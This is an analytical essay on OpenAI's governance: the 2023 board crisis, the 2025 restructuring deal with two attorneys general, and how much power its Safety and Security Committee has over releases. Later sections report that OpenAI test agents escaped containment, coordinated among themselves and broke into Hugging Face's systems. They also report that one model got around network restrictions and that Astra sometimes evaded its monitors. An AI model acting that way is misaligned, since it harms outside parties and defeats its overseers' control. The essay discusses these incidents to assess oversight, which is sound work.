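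The choice of Murati is perhaps the strongest evidence. The directors announced that they expected a "seamless transition" to her. She had supplied most or all of the screenshots in the memo, and she told the court that Altman had sown distrust and sometimes deceived her. Yet she wanted him to remain chief executive and pressed the board for a fuller justification, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported. If the directors could not persuade the colleague who had given them much of their evidence, they were unlikely to persuade hundreds of employees who had never seen it.

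Nadella also said he could not get clear reasons from the directors, and he called the affair "amateur city". His company was a defendant in the lawsuit, so he had an interest in blaming the board. Still, his complaint matches Murati's, and the directors' statement contains no specifics.

But the board was already losing people before an explanation could have made much difference. Brockman and three others left on the first day. McCauley said she had heard from others that Altman and Brockman phoned employees and told them there had been "an evil coup". Microsoft's preparations were under way within a day. Even if the board had published a better statement, staff loyalty, the pending share sale and the fear of being left behind at a failing company would still have led people to side with Altman. A fuller statement would also have had to draw on a memo that relied heavily on one colleague's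 account.

More preparation would also have made the dismissal harder to keep secret. To line up a successor, warn Microsoft and interview witnesses, the directors would have had to tell many more people, any of whom might have told Altman. He could then have tried to win over one of the four directors, which would have been enough to stop the dismissal. Sutskever's fear of this may account for some of the haste, but it doesn't account for the directors' lack of a convincing explanation on Monday, when secrecy no longer mattered.

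Poor preparation probably explains why the directors lost so quickly and with so little support, but careful directors might still have lost. They would have faced the same popular chief executive, a rich investor willing to employ his staff, and workers with a lot to lose. At most, it seems, better preparation could have persuaded enough senior researchers to stay that the rest no longer expected the company to collapse.

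### What a demand for a strong board would have to include

In March 2024 the new board announced reforms that included governance guidelines, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy, a whistleblower hotline and new committees. The hotline might have given the old directors more first-hand evidence. But the reforms did little about the staff's ability to leave together or the company's dependence on one supplier, so critics who want a board that can replace a chief executive in practice would need to ask for more.

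They could ask for a successor who has agreed in advance to take over in an emergency. Companies often keep succession plans in case a chief executive dies or falls ill, so having one need not signal distrust. Senior staff would have to respect the candidate, who would also have to be willing to take the job against the incumbent's wishes, a condition Murati did not meet. Such a person may be hard to find inside a company, because the people staff trust most are often close to the chief executive.

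The board would also need lawyers and communications advisers who do not report to management. OpenAI's directors had legal advice. Some trial witnesses blamed that advice for the fiasco, but outside experts put more weight on poor governance (Atkins 2026, *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say*). Better advice would not have fixed everything, but lawyers with a standing budget could have interviewed witnesses discreetly before the vote. WilmerHale took about three months to do this afterwards. If that was too long to keep a secret, the directors could have put Altman on leave while lawyers investigated. This might have alarmed the staff less than a dismissal and would have given him a chance to answer, though he could still have used the time to rally support.

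Commitments from suppliers would address the problem that Microsoft posed. A cloud provider could promise to keep supplying computing power for, say, a year after any change of chief executive, and not to recruit the company's staff as a group during that year. The second promise might run into competition and employment law, since it would limit where people can work. Suppliers would have some reason to agree to the first, because a supplier that depends heavily on an AI company also benefits from continuity. In April 2022, as Microsoft was preparing to invest another $10 billion in OpenAI, Nadella worried about depending on it too heavily. An AI company is best placed to ask for these commitments before it signs a deal, when it can still go elsewhere.

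The staff's financial interests are the hardest problem to solve. OpenAI made sure that its independent directors held no shares, but they still faced pressure from employees who did. Sutskever testified in 2026 that his stake was worth about $7 billion. He also said that he had not worried about losing his equity that weekend, so money does not explain everyone's behaviour. A board could at least avoid acting just before a share sale, or the company could pay staff more in cash and less in stock. Paying less in stock would make it harder to recruit against rivals that offer large stakes, and management would have little reason to choose it.

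## The directors' legal duty: OpenAI's nonprofit and the 2025 restructuring

Toner reportedly said that OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with its mission. This made legal sense because the directors owed their duty to a charity, whose purpose came before the business it controlled. In 2025, after long negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI replaced that duty with a narrower one.

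### A charity that managed a business

OpenAI's founders made it a charity in 2015 because they did not want a company that answers to stockholders, particularly Google, to build the most powerful AI. Its legal purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and it is not allowed to operate for anyone's private gain. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Donors gave the charity $130.5 million, according to an April 2025 open letter (Not For Private Gain, 2025).

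In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), the company's lawyers wrote that GPT-3, released in 2020, took over 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released in 2018. By 2018 the directors had concluded that they could not keep up on donations alone, and in 2019 they created a for-profit subsidiary that could offer investors and employees a return.

The nonprofit wholly owned the company that managed this subsidiary, so it could control anything from prices to release dates. Investors and employees signed an operating agreement under which the duty to the mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit. The charity and the business therefore had the same priorities, so directors did not have to work out which of the two a decision was for.

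Investors' returns were also capped, and any profit above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft's contract gave it no rights to AGI, which the nonprofit would govern. When investors' interests might conflict with the mission, only directors without a financial stake could vote. Altman described most of these safeguards to Congress in May 2023 and said the structure kept OpenAI focused on its long-term mission.

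A charity has no stockholders to sue directors who neglect its purpose, so state attorneys general do this instead. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general also had authority because OpenAI holds charitable assets there.

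### The plan of December 2024

In late 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors on terms that would turn the money into debt unless it became a more traditional for-profit company without profit caps, according to The Fletcher School at Tufts University. On 27 December, OpenAI (2024) announced a plan to turn its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation with ordinary stock, which would run the whole business. The nonprofit would own some of the shares and do charitable work in health care, education and science, but it would have no more say over the company than any other minority stockholder.

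OpenAI complained that the existing structure did not let its board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". This was true, but the campaigners replied that the directors could already take investors' interests into account whenever that helped the mission, and only could not favour investors at the mission's expense.

Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of AI policy, worried that a well-funded nonprofit would give the business too much room to become a "normal company", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). He wanted the nonprofit's mission to govern product decisions, including pricing and safety measures. The plan made OpenAI's mission the new company's stated public benefit, but the directors would only have had to balance it against other interests.

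### The campaign and OpenAI's reply

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had started a review on 9 October 2024, after news of a possible conversion. On 9 April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Not For Private Gain wrote to both attorneys general on 17 April. Ten former OpenAI employees signed its letter, as did the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Oliver Hart, and several law professors.

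The letter relied on *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware case in which the court held that people who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose. The signatories argued that OpenAI's purpose was to make AGI go well for humanity, whoever built it, and that control of a leading developer served this purpose better than any sum of money could. They compared the plan to a nuclear safety charity selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to spend the proceeds on other good causes.

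OpenAI could argue that the charity can't influence AGI much if its company falls behind, and OpenAI's Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, says that it must be at the cutting edge to be effective. This argument works only if humanity is better off with OpenAI in front than with a rival. The campaigners thought that what most distinguished OpenAI from its rivals was its duty to put humanity first, which it was proposing to give up.

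On 5 May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, though the profit caps would still be removed. OpenAI's lawyers said the board had consulted civic leaders and both attorneys general, and Jennings credited "engagement and prompting" by herself and Bonta. OpenAI may also have wanted to fend off an unwanted takeover. Musk had offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit in February, and the Financial Times reported that month that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting rights, possibly for that purpose.

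Not For Private Gain's second letter, on 12 May, argued that even if the nonprofit elected the company's whole board, each director would have the same duty to balance competing interests as one elected by investors. If the nonprofit fired the directors for putting profit first, their replacements would face the same facts and law, and might feel bound to make the same choice. Not For Private Gain (2025) therefore asked for a charter clause making the mission the primary duty of the company's directors and officers in every decision.

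Three days later, OpenAI's lawyers sent Bonta their reply to the April petition. They promised that the nonprofit would appoint the company's directors, could remove them at any time, and would have to consent to a sale or a change of mission. On the directors' duty, they offered only the ordinary balance that the law requires of a public benefit corporation, so as of mid-May the proposal had no rule that put the mission first. The lawyers presented the ordinary balance as an advantage because it would make the company accountable to investors.

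### The agreements of October 2025

OpenAI signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) on 27 October, and Delaware issued its Statement of No Objection the next day. Many of the 20 concessions deal with routine governance, but three resolve most of the dispute over control and duty.

The nonprofit keeps its power to choose the company's directors for as long as it holds its Class N stock.

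The company's mission must be identical to the nonprofit's, as defined in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. This requirement mattered less than it may seem, since even the December plan had given the company OpenAI's mission, but it ties both organisations to a legal text rather than to OpenAI's other statements about itself. Fortune (2026) counted six changes to OpenAI's mission statement in nine years and reported that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" when it restructured. Alnoor Ebrahim, a management scholar at Tufts, told the magazine that he took the changes as a sign that profit now ranked above safety.

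On safety and security issues, the company's charter requires directors to consider only the mission, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The rule also covers members of the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). It relies on the leeway that § 141 of the Delaware Code gives charters.

OpenAI also agreed that, with a few exceptions, the nonprofit must approve any new stock that comes with the right to vote for directors. The company has to give the nonprofit reasonable free access to staff, research and models, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. A majority of the company's directors must be independent. The attorneys general are entitled to regular meetings, and the company must publish an annual report on the mission.

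| | Before (2019 to 2025) | As proposed in December 2024 | As agreed in October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the whole business | None beyond a minority stockholder's votes | Appoints the company's directors and can remove them; can block releases through the SSC |
| Directors' duty | Mission before profit in every decision | Balance | Mission only on safety and security; balance on everything else |
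| Investors' returns | Capped, with the excess going to the nonprofit | No commitment to keep the caps | Uncapped |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profit above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion, or roughly 9% to 19% | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |
| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No commitment | The company can sell it like other products, subject to the safety rules |
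| Nonprofit's own work | Little philanthropy | Health care, education and science | Curing diseases and making society resilient to AI |

The warrant gives the nonprofit an undisclosed number of extra shares if OpenAI's stock rises at least tenfold in value within 15 years. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) raises the concern that this would make the nonprofit favour speed when the public needed caution, and might bias the SSC. The concern is reasonable, but the nonprofit's $130 billion stake already gives it plenty of reason to want OpenAI to grow.

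It is harder to say whether the nonprofit got a good price for giving up the profit caps. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the caps would have allowed payouts of $1 trillion in total, of which the nonprofit's capped stake would have earned 2%. If OpenAI eventually paid out $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received $10 billion under the old terms and would receive $130 billion under the new ones. If OpenAI paid out $10 trillion, the old terms would have given the nonprofit just over $9 trillion, against $2.6 trillion from a 26% stake. The two are equal at about $1.3 trillion. (This leaves out the warrant, which would help the nonprofit, and new share issues, which would reduce its percentage.)

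The new terms are better for the charity if OpenAI becomes a hugely successful company, but much worse if AGI produces the kind of wealth that the caps were meant to share with it. The attorneys general could check the deal with independent financial advice, which Delaware got from the investment bank Moelis. The public cannot do the same check because OpenAI has not disclosed the details of the caps or the size of the warrant.

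### One release under two duties

Imagine that OpenAI's directors are about to release a profitable model when a test suggests that it sometimes helps novices to break into computer systems. Engineers need three months to find out how serious the problem is and fix it, and waiting would cost stockholders $2 billion in profit. The directors think there is a 1 in 50 chance that releasing the model now would cause $50 billion of damage, nearly all of it to strangers, which makes an expected harm of $1 billion. Earlier access would also be worth $300 million to users, over and above what they pay. (These numbers are invented, and real directors would have much vaguer ones.)

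Directors with a duty to balance can consider all the benefits and harms. The benefits of an immediate release total $2.3 billion and the expected harm is $1 billion, so they can defend releasing the model. They could also defend waiting by giving more weight to harm to outsiders who never agreed to the risk. Because the duty permits either decision, the outcome will depend on the directors' own views and on who can remove them.

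Directors who may consider only the mission must leave out the $2 billion. They would compare $300 million of benefit to users with $1 billion of expected harm, and should delay the release. A director who voted for the release because stockholders needed the revenue would violate the company's charter. The answer would have been the same under the old structure, because it also put the mission first.

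However, a duty to the mission does not require directors to be cautious. A director could sincerely argue that the $2 billion would pay for safety research, or that a less careful rival would win the customers if OpenAI waited. These are claims about what benefits humanity, so the charter allows them. OpenAI's lawyers made a similar argument in their letter to Bonta, warning that AGI could end up with companies that lack a charitable mission if OpenAI failed to raise enough capital. Directors who find this convincing can again count much of the profit when they decide. But they would at least have to explain how the money helps humanity, and $2 billion of profit is unlikely to do $2 billion of good for people other than stockholders.

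The directors also have to recognise when a decision raises a safety question. A worrying test result clearly does. It is less clear how they should treat a launch date that leaves little time for testing, or a decision to lobby against a safety law. Not For Private Gain describes it as a shortcoming that the rule did not explicitly cover lobbying. Before 2025 the classification made no difference, because the mission came first in every decision. Now nearly all the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, and they have to keep track of which duty applies. The California Attorney General required annual training on this, which the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide.

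The charter rule also covers only the board and the committee, not the officers, whom the campaigners had wanted to include. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test in June but advised that there was no need to stop it. Not For Private Gain (2026) rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule because of this and other incidents. There is no public evidence that the directors put profit first or that they had heard about the problem. If they hadn't, a strict duty could have helped only if it also made them insist on hearing about such problems.

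### Whether OpenAI needed the change to raise money

The business case for restructuring was that OpenAI competes with companies that can raise money more easily. Its lawyers told Bonta that Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI in 2025 and Google $75 billion, and that Musk's xAI had raised over $12 billion. OpenAI could not offer investors or employees ordinary shares. Many potential investors had turned it down for that reason, and those who did invest had made their money conditional on a change. The lawyers also cited the Mozilla Foundation, a nonprofit that controls the company behind the Firefox browser, as an example of a charity pursuing its mission through a business.

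This argument is reasonable, and the late 2024 funding terms support it. But investors who demanded a simpler capital structure were not necessarily asking the nonprofit to give up control, as Not For Private Gain argued in its April letter. The profit caps made OpenAI's shares hard to value, and OpenAI could have removed them without ending the nonprofit's control.

Later events mostly support the campaigners on this point. In March 2026, with the nonprofit still appointing the board and able to halt releases, OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain calculated that, if all of that came from new shares, the nonprofit's stake fell to about 22.3% but was worth about $190 billion. So the December 2024 plan would have taken away more of the nonprofit's power than investors turned out to require. The evidence doesn't show whether they would have invested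 as much if the nonprofit had kept its old power to manage everything, or if the mission had still come first in every decision, since a rule that covers only safety is much easier for an investor to accept.

### What the campaign won

The campaigners asked for more than they got.

- They wanted the mission to come first in all decisions, and got this for safety and security.
- They wanted the nonprofit to be able to fire executives as well as directors, and got directors.
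- They wanted to keep the profit caps and the nonprofit's ownership of AGI, and got neither.
- They wanted OpenAI to keep its promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. OpenAI agreed to publish the Charter that contains the promise as its guiding principles, but did not put the promise in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would be legally binding.

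Still, the result was far better for the nonprofit than the December plan, mainly because Attorneys General Jennings and Bonta could have taken the charity's directors to court if OpenAI had refused to make changes. OpenAI had been free to ignore open letters. Some of its funding also depended on finishing the restructuring, so even a long delay would presumably have hurt. Taylor, who chairs both boards, wrote that OpenAI made several changes after talking to the two offices and that both it and the public were better off for them.

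The rule that directors may consider only the mission, and not stockholders' interests, is the best evidence of the attorneys general's leverage. OpenAI's lawyers did not offer it in May, but it was in the agreements by October. OpenAI might have wanted to keep nonprofit control anyway to deter Musk, but the rule does nothing to prevent a takeover, so that motive would not explain it.

It is harder to tell how much the campaign itself contributed. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who helped write the letters, said in *OpenAI*, a November 2025 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that public advocacy gave the attorneys general the "courage of their convictions" against a rich opponent. He has an obvious interest in thinking so. Jennings began her review six months before the first Not For Private Gain letter, and her announcement does not mention the campaigners. But their May letter identified the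 gap in the revised plan that the mission-only rule partly fills. I think the letters gave the attorneys general useful arguments and political cover, but no new powers.

The critics also wanted different things. The April petitioners asked Bonta to give the nonprofit's assets to charities independent of OpenAI. The advocacy group Public Citizen urged both officials to reject a later plan to give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake. Its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argued that OpenAI had clearly been functioning as a for-profit company since at least November 2023. On that view, the nonprofit's control was already a fiction and there was little point in preserving it. The attorneys general instead chose something closer to Not For Private Gain's approach of keeping the charity in place and strengthening it.

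In November 2025, Not For Private Gain called the outcome a "substantial improvement" on the original proposal, and in September 2026 it called it a "major loss for the public". The two judgments are compatible because the second compares the outcome with OpenAI's previous structure. The nonprofit no longer manages the business, and the mission no longer takes priority in most decisions. 80,000 Hours reports that, under the new terms, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology run until 2032 and include AGI. Whitmer called this part a "poignant loss".

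The old structure was also weaker in practice than on paper, as the directors found in November 2023, so the nonprofit gave up less power in the restructuring than the documents suggest. But the old duty covered every decision and gave the attorneys general grounds to question any of them. Their rights are now firmer but apply to fewer decisions.

Campaigners could not easily repeat this at another AI company. The attorneys general had a say because OpenAI began as a charity and wanted to restructure. Anthropic, Google and Meta have no charitable parent for a state official to protect, so critics who want those companies' directors to put safety before profit would have to persuade the people who control the companies or get a legislature to change the law.

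## Stopping a release: OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The rule that directors may consider only the mission works only if they hear about safety problems and can act on them. At OpenAI this depends mostly on the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a few part-time directors of the nonprofit who can delay or stop a release. Anthropic's trustees cannot do this; they can only replace some of the people who decide. The SSC also lacked this power at first, when it was an advisory group that included Altman.

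### How the committee gained its power

OpenAI's board created the committee on 28 May 2024. Sutskever and another senior safety researcher, Jan Leike, had left earlier that month, and Leike had accused the company of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI had also just begun training its next major model. The board gave the committee 90 days to review the company's safeguards and recommend changes, but kept the power to decide on them (OpenAI, 2024).

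Altman was one of four directors on the committee, with Taylor, D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. The other five members were OpenAI employees, namely the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment and security. This was a sensible group for an internal review, because the employees knew the systems better than any outsider, but it was poorly placed to restrain the chief executive, since Altman and people who ultimately worked for him held six of the nine seats.

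The committee recommended that it be made independent, and OpenAI agreed in September 2024. Altman, Taylor and the employees left the committee. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and the other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general. The committee could now delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with a safety concern. But OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) says that the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board". That might mean that either body could delay a launch, or that the committee needed the board's agreement. In the second case, Altman would probably have had a vote on each delay, because he was on the full board.

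The October 2025 restructuring removed most of this ambiguity. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General, the committee itself can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". The restructuring also gave the business its own board, and the agreement kept the committee with the nonprofit.

| | May 2024 | September 2024 | October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
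| Chair | Bret Taylor | Zico Kolter | Zico Kolter, who may not be a director of the company |
| Altman | Member | Not a member, but on the full board | Not a member, but on both the nonprofit's and the company's boards |
| Power over releases | Could make recommendations | Could delay a release "along with the full board" | Can require safety measures or halt a release |
| Backing from outside OpenAI | None | None | Agreements with two attorneys general |

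### How a release reaches the committee

OpenAI's staff test a new model first. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. Management then briefs the committee on the safety evaluations for "major" releases. The committee also receives reports on models already in use. Kolter can attend the company's board meetings as an observer and see all the safety information its directors receive.

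Nearly all of this information comes from management, which chooses what to put in a briefing and presumably which releases count as major. OpenAI has not published what a briefing must contain or how long before a launch the committee must receive it. Members who see worrying results a month before launch can ask for more tests. If they see them two days before, when the company has already told customers the date, they must either delay the launch and embarrass the company publicly or accept a risk they have had no time to understand.

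The members can then approve the release, ask for more information, require extra safeguards or stop it. The agreement lets them act even where the risk thresholds "would otherwise permit release", so they can do more than check whether the company followed its own rules. Suppose a model scores slightly below the level at which OpenAI considers it dangerous for hacking, but the testers had little time and think they may have missed something. A promise to hold back only models above the threshold would allow this release, but the committee could still stop it.

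It is less clear what happens if management disagrees. The agreement requires a contract between the nonprofit and the company that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. A company that ignored the committee would presumably breach that contract, and the nonprofit could also remove the company's directors. But nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board, as do three of the four committee members OpenAI named in September 2024. If the other directors thought the committee was too cautious, they might be able to reduce its authority. The agreement requires them to notify the California Attorney General before a material change, but not to get his consent.

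OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the board resolution of 15 September 2024 that sets out the committee's authority. Outsiders therefore do not know how many members must agree to stop a release, whether the full nonprofit board can overrule them, or what happens if the committee does nothing. An "approval right" suggests that a release needs the committee's consent, while a power to halt suggests that it goes ahead unless the committee stops it. This matters because the members are part-time and have other jobs. If a release needs their approval, briefing them late delays the launch, but otherwise it helps the company by leaving them less time to object.

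### What counts as safety, and what counts as a release

The committee's power covers "safety and security", which the public agreements do not define. Kolter reads the phrase broadly, saying in an Associated Press interview carried by Fortune (2025) that the committee was "not just talking about existential concerns" but about the whole range of problems that widely used AI systems raise. The article's examples ranged from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that harm people's mental health. The OpenAI Foundation likewise describes the committee as governing safety practices "across all of OpenAI".

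These statements help, but the agreement determines what the company must submit for approval. It describes the approval right only as "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, and OpenAI hasn't described that practice. Not For Private Gain, for example, asks whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's 2026 contract with the Pentagon. Management could call this an ordinary sale to a government customer, while a committee member could reply that how an army uses a model is a safety question. The committee could require a review if the approval right were defined broadly enough to cover the contract, but otherwise it could only request one.

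Timing raises a similar problem. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment to employees, and external deployment to customers. The committee's power is clearest over external deployment, but a model may be able to do damage much earlier if the company trains it to use tools and its containment fails.

The agreement is ambiguous about whether the committee can intervene before a release. The committee's general task is to oversee safety practices in "model development and deployment", and the approval right covers actions within that task, which could include refusing to let a dangerous training run continue. But the strongest measure the agreement names is halting a release, and "up to and including" could mean that this is the limit. A company that wanted to keep training could plausibly defend the narrower reading.

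On 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documents should be required before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It was still working on a framework for this. If the framework required the committee's approval, it would resolve most of the doubt about training. If it left approval to research managers, it would add paperwork that may be useful, but no independent decision.

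### Two formal delays

The fullest account of how the committee has used its power is Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit on 12 May 2026, about 20 months after he became chair. He said the committee had "sort of formally requested a delay" twice, and that its requests for more data before a final review had delayed models on many other occasions. He reported no pushback from the company. Based on his testimony, Not For Private Gain, which is generally critical of OpenAI, rated the company compliant with this part of the agreements.

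So the committee does not approve everything automatically. Kolter was under oath, and the informal delays sound like a competent reviewer finding a gap in the evidence. But he didn't say which models were delayed, for how long, or why, so the delays could have been three-day waits for a missing test result or three-month waits for a new safeguard. OpenAI also had an interest in showing the jury that its nonprofit still had real control, although that would be a poor reason for a director to invent specific events.

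The lack of pushback is hard to interpret. Management may respect the committee, as its designers would want, or the committee may never have asked for a major sacrifice. Management's acceptance of a minor delay is little evidence of what it would do if the committee stopped the most important launch of the year while a competitor was about to release something similar. There is no public example of the committee insisting on a delay against management's objections.

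### The Hugging Face incident

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running as agents in a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages and around 700 joined the attack. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so there was no launch for the committee to stop. The incident bears instead on the committee's oversight of how OpenAI develops models.

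The table relies on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Not For Private Gain's review for what the staff knew.

| 2026 | What OpenAI's staff noticed or did | Committee's known part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | One team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they should not have | None |
| 27 June | Responders linked suspicious activity to the test, but advised that stopping it "was not required" | None |
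| 4 to 7 July | Agents crashed an internal service; staff repaired it and resumed the tests | None |
| From 11 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, and staff did not notice | None |
| 19 to 21 July | An alert led staff to the agents and then to the link with Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed | None |
| 24 July | OpenAI said that it was reviewing the incident | Oversight of the review |

Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anybody told the committee about the earlier failures. OpenAI's explanation suggests that nobody told it anything useful. The leaders who handled the July outage either did not know about the messages another team had seen in May or did not understand their significance. If the two teams had not shared this information, it is unlikely to have reached the committee's few part-time directors.

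This is a partial defence of the committee. Board committees don't read server logs, and its members can't be blamed for concealing or ignoring something they never heard about. But the committee's job is to review the company's safety processes, and those processes failed. OpenAI used automated monitors on many of its training runs to check models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but not on these tests. The company later estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

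Even without knowing about any incident, a committee member could have asked in 2025 which tests of dangerous abilities ran without monitoring, and perhaps one did. Monitoring those tests would have cost money, since the expanded monitoring that OpenAI later adopted adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Directors must ignore stockholders' interests when weighing that expense against safety, if they get to decide at all.

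On 24 July, an OpenAI spokesperson said the review had "oversight from our Safety and Security Committee" (Fortune, 2026). When OpenAI published its findings on 26 August, it credited outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, and pointed to a separate investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, but it did not describe what the committee had done. OpenAI admitted weaknesses in how staff had escalated early warnings and promised clearer rules on who must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The obvious addition would be a rule that serious incidents go to the committee within a fixed number of days.

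### Who ordered the pauses

That summer, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company delayed parts of the development and release of Astra, its next flagship model, and restarted the large run on 28 August. After another model in training got around network restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT Home, a Chinese technology news site. IT Home also reported that OpenAI admitted its releases are slower because it now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour during training.

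These expensive decisions show that OpenAI will sometimes give up speed for safety, but they are poor evidence about the committee, because OpenAI's August and September posts about the pauses describe what "we" did and never mention the committee. For the most serious monitoring alerts, the safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. This seems right, since an emergency shouldn't have to wait for a committee meeting.

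The committee may still have pushed for the longer pauses in private. Kolter's testimony suggests that it often gets its way informally, so OpenAI's silence does not show that the committee was inactive. But if management made these decisions alone, it can reverse them alone, and the public posts would look the same whether or not the committee was involved. The decision to restart matters more here than the decision to stop, because almost any company would stop after its agents had broken into somebody else's systems. An independent body is most useful a few weeks later, when the fixes look fairly good and the delay is costing a lot.

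The committee clearly had power over Astra, because it was a release. Astra was also the first model that OpenAI placed at the "Critical" level for hacking ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the launch on 3 September, reports that Astra was better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised limits. However, Astra was harder to monitor and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. Monitoring was one of OpenAI's main responses to the Hugging Face incident, so the committee faced a difficult question. A reasonable member could have concluded that better behaviour outweighed weaker monitoring. The overview does not report what the committee concluded or any conditions it set.

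The public may learn more through the courts. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and Bonta said that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These are allegations, and the incidents may vary a lot in seriousness. But if the figure is roughly right, the committee should have had many chances to hear about problems before and after July.

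### Part-time members without known staff

Not For Private Gain argues that the committee's part-time members need their own staff. Christiano, who joined in September, also advises a US government agency that tests AI models, where he recuses himself from matters involving OpenAI. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring. The campaigners found hires for grantmaking and general operations but none for overseeing the company. The nonprofit also had no chief executive. As of September 2026, the campaigners rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with its duty to give the nonprofit people and resources.

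OpenAI would answer that the committee can draw on the company. It promised in 2024 that members would have regular contact with its safety and security teams. At the trial, Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI and described what their teams do, according to Lopatto and Field's (2026) courtroom report. Taylor testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". A small office at the nonprofit could not match the expertise of 200 specialists who work with the models every day.

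But those specialists work for the managers whose decisions the committee reviews. They can answer a member's question well and still have no reason to suggest it. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, some employees had seen an important warning sign in May, but the people in charge of the response in July did not know what it meant. Two or three analysts who reported to Kolter and had access to the company's incident records might have made the connection, though they might also have missed it, as OpenAI's own experts did. The cost would be trivial for a company of this size, and the nonprofit's board has the final say on what support is reasonable, so it seems the committee could have staff if the nonprofit's directors wanted it to.

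OpenAI can also reorganise the teams the committee relies on. In August 2026 it dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the team's duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-written summary of press reports. Kolter had listed the team among the company's safety groups at the trial three months earlier. The new arrangement may work as well or better, but a committee with its own analysts would have someone to check whether it does.

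The committee can also learn about problems from employees who are willing to speak up, but speaking up may be getting harder. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the committee and two other bodies, they wrote that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns. They denied leaking to the press or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs allowed. Their account is one side of a dispute, and they have reason to present it favourably. But the fear they describe would be a problem even if OpenAI had good grounds to dismiss them, because a committee without staff hears about trouble mainly from management and from employees willing to go around management.

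Outside assessors could fill part of the gap. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026 that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company. They will have access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring records, ITPro reported, and METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. This is more independent scrutiny than the committee is publicly known to have had. The work would help the committee most if members could commission it and read the results before management did. ITPro describes OpenAI's own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's findings.

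### Anthropic's safety and risk committee

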